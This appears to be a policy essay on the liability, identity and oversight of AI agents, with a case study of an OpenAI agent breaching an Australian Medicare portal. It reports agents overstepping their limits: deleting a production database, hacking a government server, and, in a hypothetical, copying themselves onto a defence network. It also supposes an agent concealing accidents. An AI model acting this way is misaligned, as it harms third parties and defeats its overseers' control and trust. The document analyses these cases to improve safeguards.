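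The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of negligence, and it counts software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 directive, which left the status of software unclear. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider its ability to keep learning after release.

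The directive lets individuals claim compensation for injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not for purely financial loss, so it wouldn't help the association. It also excludes data used for professional purposes, even though the loss of business data is likely to be a common accident with AI agents. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a coding agent that deleted a small software company's production database in April 2026. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier to sue over harm from AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

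This leaves a gap for people harmed by an agent's mistake. If Marta carelessly hit a cyclist while collecting the tents for her employer, the employer would normally have to pay even if it had done nothing wrong. That rule covers employees but not tools, so someone harmed by an AI agent usually has to prove that a person was careless or the product was defective. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) argues that this is difficult when the user did not fully choose the harmful course and the developer did not specifically foresee it. Yao would keep the ordinary product rules where AI is purely a tool, and treat joint planning and an agent's autonomous drift as separate cases.

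### When nobody can find the principal

The rules so far depend on the victim knowing whose agent caused the harm. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* describes a website where AI agents hire people for errands. One listing, from February 2026, was for delivering a cold Pepsi to "David" at the door of a club in Barcelona. If David hadn't paid, the courier might have had only a first name to identify him by. A human agent who conceals her principal is personally liable for the deal, but software can't be held liable.

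When agents create or hire other agents, it is harder to tell whose act it is. Kolt explains that the common law generally forbids agents to appoint subagents unless they reasonably believe that the principal consents, or an emergency arises when they can't reach the principal. The emergency exception could apply often when principals are absent, so a mandate should state whether the agent may bring in others and how much they may spend.

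A human agent also answers to the principal for the subagents she appoints, but an AI agent can't. If the purchasing agent hires another company's negotiating agent, and that agent agrees to pay €15,000, the association and the company could each claim that the other was the person "using" the system under the Model Law.

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a worse case. A user accepts an AI assistant's offer to speed up her internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out cheap open-source agents, some of which use a network mapping service. Three months later, the FBI arrives because her home has been using a defence contractor's network. The open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the agent that authorised the connection.

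Arbel and colleagues describe two kinds of identity that the law would need for AI agents. "Thin" identity connects each action to a responsible human, while "thick" identity distinguishes one AI agent from another as a lasting unit with its own goals. Thin identity would be enough to bill the user or a company. They think thick identity is also necessary because human owners can't fully control capable agents, so the law should give the agents themselves a reason to behave.

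### Should the law register agents or make them legal persons?

Blycha and colleagues focus on thin identity. They argue that current technical protocols can show that an agent exists and has permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it. They propose an independent registry that ties every agent to at least one identified legal person. Each agent would carry its mandate in a form that computers can check before the agent acts, and the responsible person could revoke its authority. In the case of the tents, such a check could have blocked the order at €10,000.

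The main objection to a registry is that people who intend harm won't register. They can run a downloadable model on their own computers, much as criminals drive cars with false number plates. Blycha and colleagues suggest that organisations should admit only registered agents, which would at least keep unregistered ones out of banks and large shops. But a registered owner may have no money, and registration doesn't settle whether she should pay for harm she took care to avoid.

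Arbel and colleagues propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, owned by humans and run by AIs, to provide both kinds of identity. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued, and the law would recognise its actions only if they carried its digital certificate. Almost any goal requires money and computing power, so the AIs in charge would have reason to share control only with agents with the same goals, and to avoid causing harm that might make the A-corp lose its assets. A-corps that failed to do this would tend to run out of money.

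This depends on AI agents responding to losses roughly as companies do. An agent built to value its own resources might also protect them at its principal's expense. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who points out that this would create "the very conflicts of interest that agency law tries to solve". Such an agent might hide an accident to avoid paying for it, as some companies do. A-corps that fail could also harm many people before failing.

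Leibo and colleagues take a more flexible approach, treating legal personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that lawmakers can take apart. An AI agent could then make contracts and face sanctions without being able to vote, and no one would have to decide whether it is conscious. Their examples include New Zealand's Whanganui River, which became a legal person in 2017, and the law that allows courts to arrest ships. Their proposal is most useful for an agent that has outlived its owner.

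If an agent does have an owner, giving it legal personhood could shield the owner from liability. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance each year of causing €1 million of harm, and the owner could halve that chance for €1,000 a year. The precaution would prevent an average of €5,000 of harm a year, so an owner who was fully liable should pay for it. If only the agent were liable and it held €20,000, the precaution would reduce its payments to victims by an average of only €100 a year, and the owner would have no financial reason to take it. Victims would also receive at most €20,000.

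Compulsory insurance could reduce this problem, as it does for cars. Arbel and colleagues would also let courts hold an A-corp's owners responsible when they could reasonably have prevented the harm. But much of the protection for victims would then come from the insurer and the owners, and a registry could require both without making the agent a legal person.

In an abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan argues that legal personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient. Corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have all acted through human officeholders who can be found, questioned, prosecuted and replaced. The Whanganui River, for instance, has two human representatives. An AI agent can already act without such an officeholder, and declaring it a legal person would not provide one.

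For agents with known owners, a registry with compulsory insurance looks better than legal personhood. The case for personhood is stronger when there is no owner to shield from liability, but even then a court mainly needs the power to freeze the agent's funds and shut down its servers. A legislature could grant that power without making the agent a legal person.

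## How can a wrong decision be noticed, stopped and put right?

A court that freezes an agent's funds can make somebody pay for a mistake, but only after the harm has happened. People can also set limits on the agent before it starts, stop it while it works, or find the mistake soon enough to undo it. Which of these helps most depends largely on how many of the agent's mistakes can still be undone.

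### How many errors last?

Suppose an agent makes N decisions and gets a share e of them wrong. A share r of the errors is irreversible, and people correct a share c of the others in time. The number of lasting errors is

N·e·[r + (1 − r)(1 − c)]

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions with an error rate of 2%, 10% of the errors are irreversible (r), and people correct 80% of the rest (c). The agent makes 20 errors. Two are irreversible, and people fail to correct 3.6 of the other 18, so 5.6 errors remain. If the decisions are lethal strikes, r is 100% and all 20 errors remain, however good the later review is.

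| Change | Lasting errors if 10% are irreversible | Lasting errors if all are irreversible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5.6 | 20 |
| People correct 90% of reversible errors instead of 80% | 3.8 | 20 |
| People correct every reversible error | 2 | 20 |
| The agent makes half as many errors | 2.8 | 10 |

Review after the act therefore protects voters better than it protects the targets of military strikes. Members can still reverse their delegate's vote, but an inquiry into a strike can only lower the error rate in the next campaign.

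Whether an error can be reversed depends partly on when someone tries to reverse it. If someone can divert a missile in flight, the decision to fire it is reversible until it lands. A budget vote is reversible until the association pays the bills.

If the organisation relies on complaints, the correction rate, c, also depends on the affected person learning of the decision, challenging it and winning in time. Suppose 90% learn of it, half of those challenge it, and 80% of the challenges succeed. Then c is only 36%, and 13.5 of the 20 errors last. For c to reach 80%, each of the three steps has to work about 93% of the time. An organisation can do better by rechecking its own decisions without waiting for complaints.

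An average correction rate of 80% may also hide a large inequality. Suppose half of the errors affect people who are good at dealing with officials and get 95% of their reversible errors corrected, while the other half affect people who get only 65% of theirs corrected. The total is still 5.6 lasting errors, but the second group suffers 4.15 of them.

The formula treats a corrected error as harmless, but the error has often done lasting harm by then. A family that gets its benefit back after eight months may already have lost its home.

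### Before the agent acts

A narrow mandate rules out whole kinds of mistake. A €10,000 cap on the association's purchasing agent would have stopped the order for tents, but it would also rule out a good offer at €10,500, and someone has to handle the purchases the agent turns down. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) recommends that permissions cover people as well as resources, since access to a shared calendar doesn't imply authority to cancel a colleague's meeting. A mandate can still fail if it sets the goal but leaves the means open. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into an Australian government server to get data.

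An expiry date ends the agent's authority unless the principal renews it. This would have helped the Arbitrum voters who may have forgotten that their agents were still voting. The drawbacks are that renewing takes effort and that authority may lapse halfway through a job. Expiry gives no protection if people renew without thinking, or if the situation can change well before the period ends, as it can during the radar drone's two hours.

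The principal can also tell the agent when to stop and ask. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions, 20 of them wrong, and refers the 100 it is least sure about to a person. If those 100 include 12 of the errors and the person decides them all correctly, reading a tenth of the files removes more than half of the errors. The other eight errors remain because the agent was confident about them.

Shi and DiFranzo argue that when an agent asks for confirmation matters more than how often it asks. Users who have to confirm every click soon approve without reading, and a question that comes after the payment is too late. The agent should ask just before a step that is hard to reverse and state the step's exact effect, such as the itinerary, the final price and the names of the travellers.

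A delay before a decision takes full effect gives people more time to reverse it. In June 2016, an attacker exploited faulty code to take about 3.6 million ether, then worth more than $50 million, from The DAO, an investment fund that ran as software on the Ethereum network. The fund's rules kept the attacker from withdrawing the money for several weeks. Ethereum's users argued about what to do, and in July most of them adopted a change to the network that returned the money. A minority objected on principle to rewriting past transactions and kept the old version running as a separate currency.

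Delaying action on a decision can itself cause harm. A claimant may need her benefit this week, and a radar left intact may guide a missile tonight. Delay also achieves nothing if nobody reviews the decision before it takes effect.

### While the agent is working

Alerts can give a person time to stop an agent that is going wrong. But errors are rare, so most alerts will be false even with a good detector. Suppose 20 of 1,000 decisions are wrong, and a detector catches 90% of the errors but also flags 5% of the correct decisions. It will produce 18 true alerts and 49 false ones. Staff who find that nearly three in four alerts are false will be tempted to dismiss them all. The person who gets the alert must also have a duty to act on it. The lack of such a duty may have been the problem at Minab, where commanders reportedly bypassed warnings.

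Revocation cancels the agent's permissions. It works best if a central service checks the permission before each action, because an agent with a day-long pass can otherwise keep acting until the pass expires. These checks slow the agent down, and someone with the authority to revoke has to be on call. Revocation may also miss other agents that were given parts of the task by the first one, and it can't recall a message the agent has already sent.

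An agent that has lost contact can't receive a revocation, so it needs a default. The principal could require a fresh signal every five minutes and have the agent stop if none arrives. The agent could then act for up to five minutes after losing contact. A shorter interval reduces this risk, but briefer faults would then stop the agent. In war, an enemy could stop a whole fleet of drones with this default by jamming the signal, so armies have a reason to prefer weapons that keep operating without contact, regardless of the deactivation duties that states discuss in Geneva.

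Stopping an agent isn't always safe. A drone over a city still has to land somewhere, and an agent that controls a patient's drug pump must not simply switch it off. A delegate that abstains could leave a meeting without a quorum. For each task, the principal has to choose what the agent will do by default if it loses contact, and the only convincing way to test that default is to cut the connection on purpose.

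### After the act

People can't put a mistake right unless they can find out what happened. Many agents keep detailed logs, but Shi and DiFranzo point out that these mostly help developers find bugs. A log may show that the agent sent a message without showing who authorised it to write to that person, which policy allowed it or who can retract it. Someone affected by the message needs little beyond those facts. Recording everything is a poor solution because it exposes the private data of staff and customers and may still leave out the authorisation.

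People also need to be told when a decision has affected them, especially those who never delegated anything and so have no reason to look for an agent's mistake. A notice costs little to send, but it can bring embarrassment, complaints and lawsuits, so the organisation that ought to send it often has a motive to wait.

The next requirement is contestability, the practical ability of an affected person to challenge a decision and have it changed. Someone has to read the challenge, look at evidence other than the agent's own account, and have the power to reverse the decision, so a feedback form alone isn't enough. The affected person needs a reference number that identifies the action, and enough time to discover the harm before the organisation deletes the evidence. She must also be able to complain even if she isn't the agent's user. If a colleague's agent cancels her flight, she needs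 the same remedy as the colleague.

How well an appeal works depends largely on who has to prove what and whether the decision takes effect before the appeal is decided. If a claimant must produce payslips from years ago, many wrong decisions will stand, but an agency that has to prove every case afresh will spend more on each appeal. Suspending the decision during the appeal protects people who are in the right, though some others will then appeal only to gain time.

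If the appeal succeeds, the organisation still has to repair the damage. Shi and DiFranzo warn against confusing this with error handling, in which an agent tries the task again. A second attempt may make things worse once the agent has issued a refund or cancelled a booking. Programmers can restore an old version of a file, but they cannot recall a release that other people have copied. Compensation can cover some of the remaining loss, but it is inadequate for someone who has lost their home.

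Software tends to repeat its mistakes, so one successful appeal is evidence that similar cases may also be wrong. The organisation should look for those cases itself and correct the system that produced them. It also has to test the correction, because fixing one kind of error can cause another. Appeals achieve much less when an organisation corrects only the decisions that were appealed. From 2017, tribunal members rejected some Robodebt debts that had been calculated by averaging income, but the department kept using the method until 2019.

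### Few public documents describe a remedy

Shi and DiFranzo also studied how many of these safeguards an outsider can find in public documents about AI agents. They started from known sources on subjects such as tool use and security, then searched academic databases, official documentation and engineering notes. A document qualified if it met three conditions:

- It described a system that could do more than produce a single piece of text.
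- It showed at least one mechanism between the AI model and the outside world.
- It gave enough detail to assess at least two functions, such as permissions or logs.

The final set contained 63 documents from 2020 onwards, of which 46 were research papers. The other 17 included technical documentation and governance frameworks. One person did the main coding.

| What the document clearly described | Documents (of 63) |
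| --- | --- |
| The tools through which the agent acts | 40 |
| Monitoring or records of its actions | 37 |
| Effects on third parties | 30 |
| A checkpoint before a consequential action | 6 |
| An independent check of the result | 4 |
| A way to undo or repair the effects | 2 |
| A way to challenge an action | 1 |

Effects on third parties, such as customers and colleagues, were clear in 30 documents, but Shi and DiFranzo found that these people rarely got notice or a way to challenge the agent's action. The paper gives no count for notice. Only one document had a clear route to a challenge, and it was about contestable AI in general, not a working agent. Another 28 mentioned something relevant, such as feedback, but without enough detail to tell whether it would lead to a review.

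Part of this gap is unsurprising, because several of the papers describe tests with simulated customers, who don't need an appeals process, and a company may describe its complaints procedure in terms of service that the sample left out. Shi and DiFranzo accept that deployed agents may have safeguards that the documents don't mention. They also selected the documents for their technical detail, and they report no second coder's results, although the line between "clear" and "partial" is a matter of judgement. None of the 17 sources that were not research papers clearly explained how to repair the effects of an action. This omission is harder to excuse, because these sources include the documentation an organisation might read before deploying an agent.

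### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models broke into an Australian government server. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then hacked into the agency Services Australia's statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system.

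| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Who knew? |
| --- | --- |
| 19 June | Apparently nobody; the agent retrieved public and non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team, after a review of "billions" of past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed a Services Australia inbox for tips from the public |
| 11 September | The agency's cybersecurity team found the email in a daily sweep |
| 15 September | The team confirmed that the portal had a vulnerability |
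| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials |
| 24 September | The public |

News of the breach took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. For up to 54 of those days OpenAI hadn't noticed the breach, for at least 29 it knew but hadn't told the agency, and for the last nine the news was passing through the government.

According to Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, OpenAI waited because it wanted time to investigate and give the government a full account. This is understandable, since a first report may be wrong and cause needless alarm. But even with a rough description, Services Australia could have started looking for the vulnerability in August, and other intruders might also have found it before anyone fixed it.

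OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises for both the access and the response. The company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary inquiry that it is "better to inform, even with partial information" (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had complained about both the delay and how OpenAI gave notice, according to Mcguirk's *Australia's prime minister criticizes OpenAI over government website security breach* (2026).

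OpenAI also decided which incidents were serious enough to disclose. Smalley and Greig report that it judged the incident at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare not serious enough, because the agent's activity "seemed consistent with public access". Yet Information Age describes that incident as a failed attempt to get non-public data. The institute would probably have wanted to know, and an organisation whose agent has caused a problem is a poor judge of what its victims need to be told.

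The government was slow as well. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* finds that the government had designed its procedures for malicious attacks rather than novel incidents like this one, so the wider implications didn't get early attention. The review also calls the timeliness and method of OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate".

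The damage seems to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, and Albanese called the direct implications minor, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). He announced a dedicated AI safety regulator in November. It would be able to penalise companies that don't "rapidly" report cybersecurity incidents, and the review recommends that the government consider a fixed time limit for reporting.

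A time limit on reporting would help, but it would not shorten the longest delay. The EU's data protection law gives organisations 72 hours to report a breach of personal data to the regulator after they become aware of it. A similar rule would have cut OpenAI's 29-day delay to three days and the total to 66. The other large reduction has to come from noticing the problem sooner. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have detected the agent's activity and alerted staff to review it urgently. It has also blocked live internet access in the affected research environments, where agents now see only stored copies of web pages, and it is checking its agents' tests back to November 2025. CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reports that the Australian government told departments to review their outdated computer systems.

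### Reporting harm to civilians

Services Australia received an email, but a family that loses someone in an air strike may hear nothing. Its closest equivalent to an appeal is civilian-harm reporting. In the US system, troops, relatives, journalists and monitoring groups such as Airwars can make an allegation. Military staff compare it with strike logs, video and other information to decide whether a US operation more likely than not harmed civilians. If so, the military may investigate further, acknowledge the harm, offer a voluntary payment and pass the lessons on to commanders.

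The process takes staff time, and an enemy can submit false allegations, so some checking is reasonable. Checking tends to fail when staff compare a claim only with the military's own records, which may contain the original mistake. In 2021, The New York Times examined more than 1,300 of the Pentagon's assessments, mostly from the war against the Islamic State, and found that investigators had hardly ever visited a site or interviewed survivors. People whose claims the military rejects, such as the Syrian farm labourer Barakat, have no independent body to turn to.

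Outsiders sometimes correct the record. On 29 August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed an aid worker and nine members of his family, seven of them children. The Pentagon at first defended the strike as an attack on a terrorist. It admitted the mistake 19 days later, after reporters had visited the house and traced the man's movements that day. Strikes in places reporters can't reach are much less likely to get this scrutiny.

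In 2022 the Pentagon started a programme intended to make such corrections routine by placing specialist staff in the commands that carry out strikes. By the time of the war with Iran, cuts had left Central Command with only one specialist. If one in a hundred of the roughly 13,500 US strikes in Iran led to an allegation, and each allegation took 40 hours to assess, that person would need about three years to assess them all.

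An assessment can protect other civilians only if it reaches commanders while they are still choosing targets. The former team of ten could have done the same work in under four months. A year of their salaries would cost roughly as much as one Tomahawk missile.
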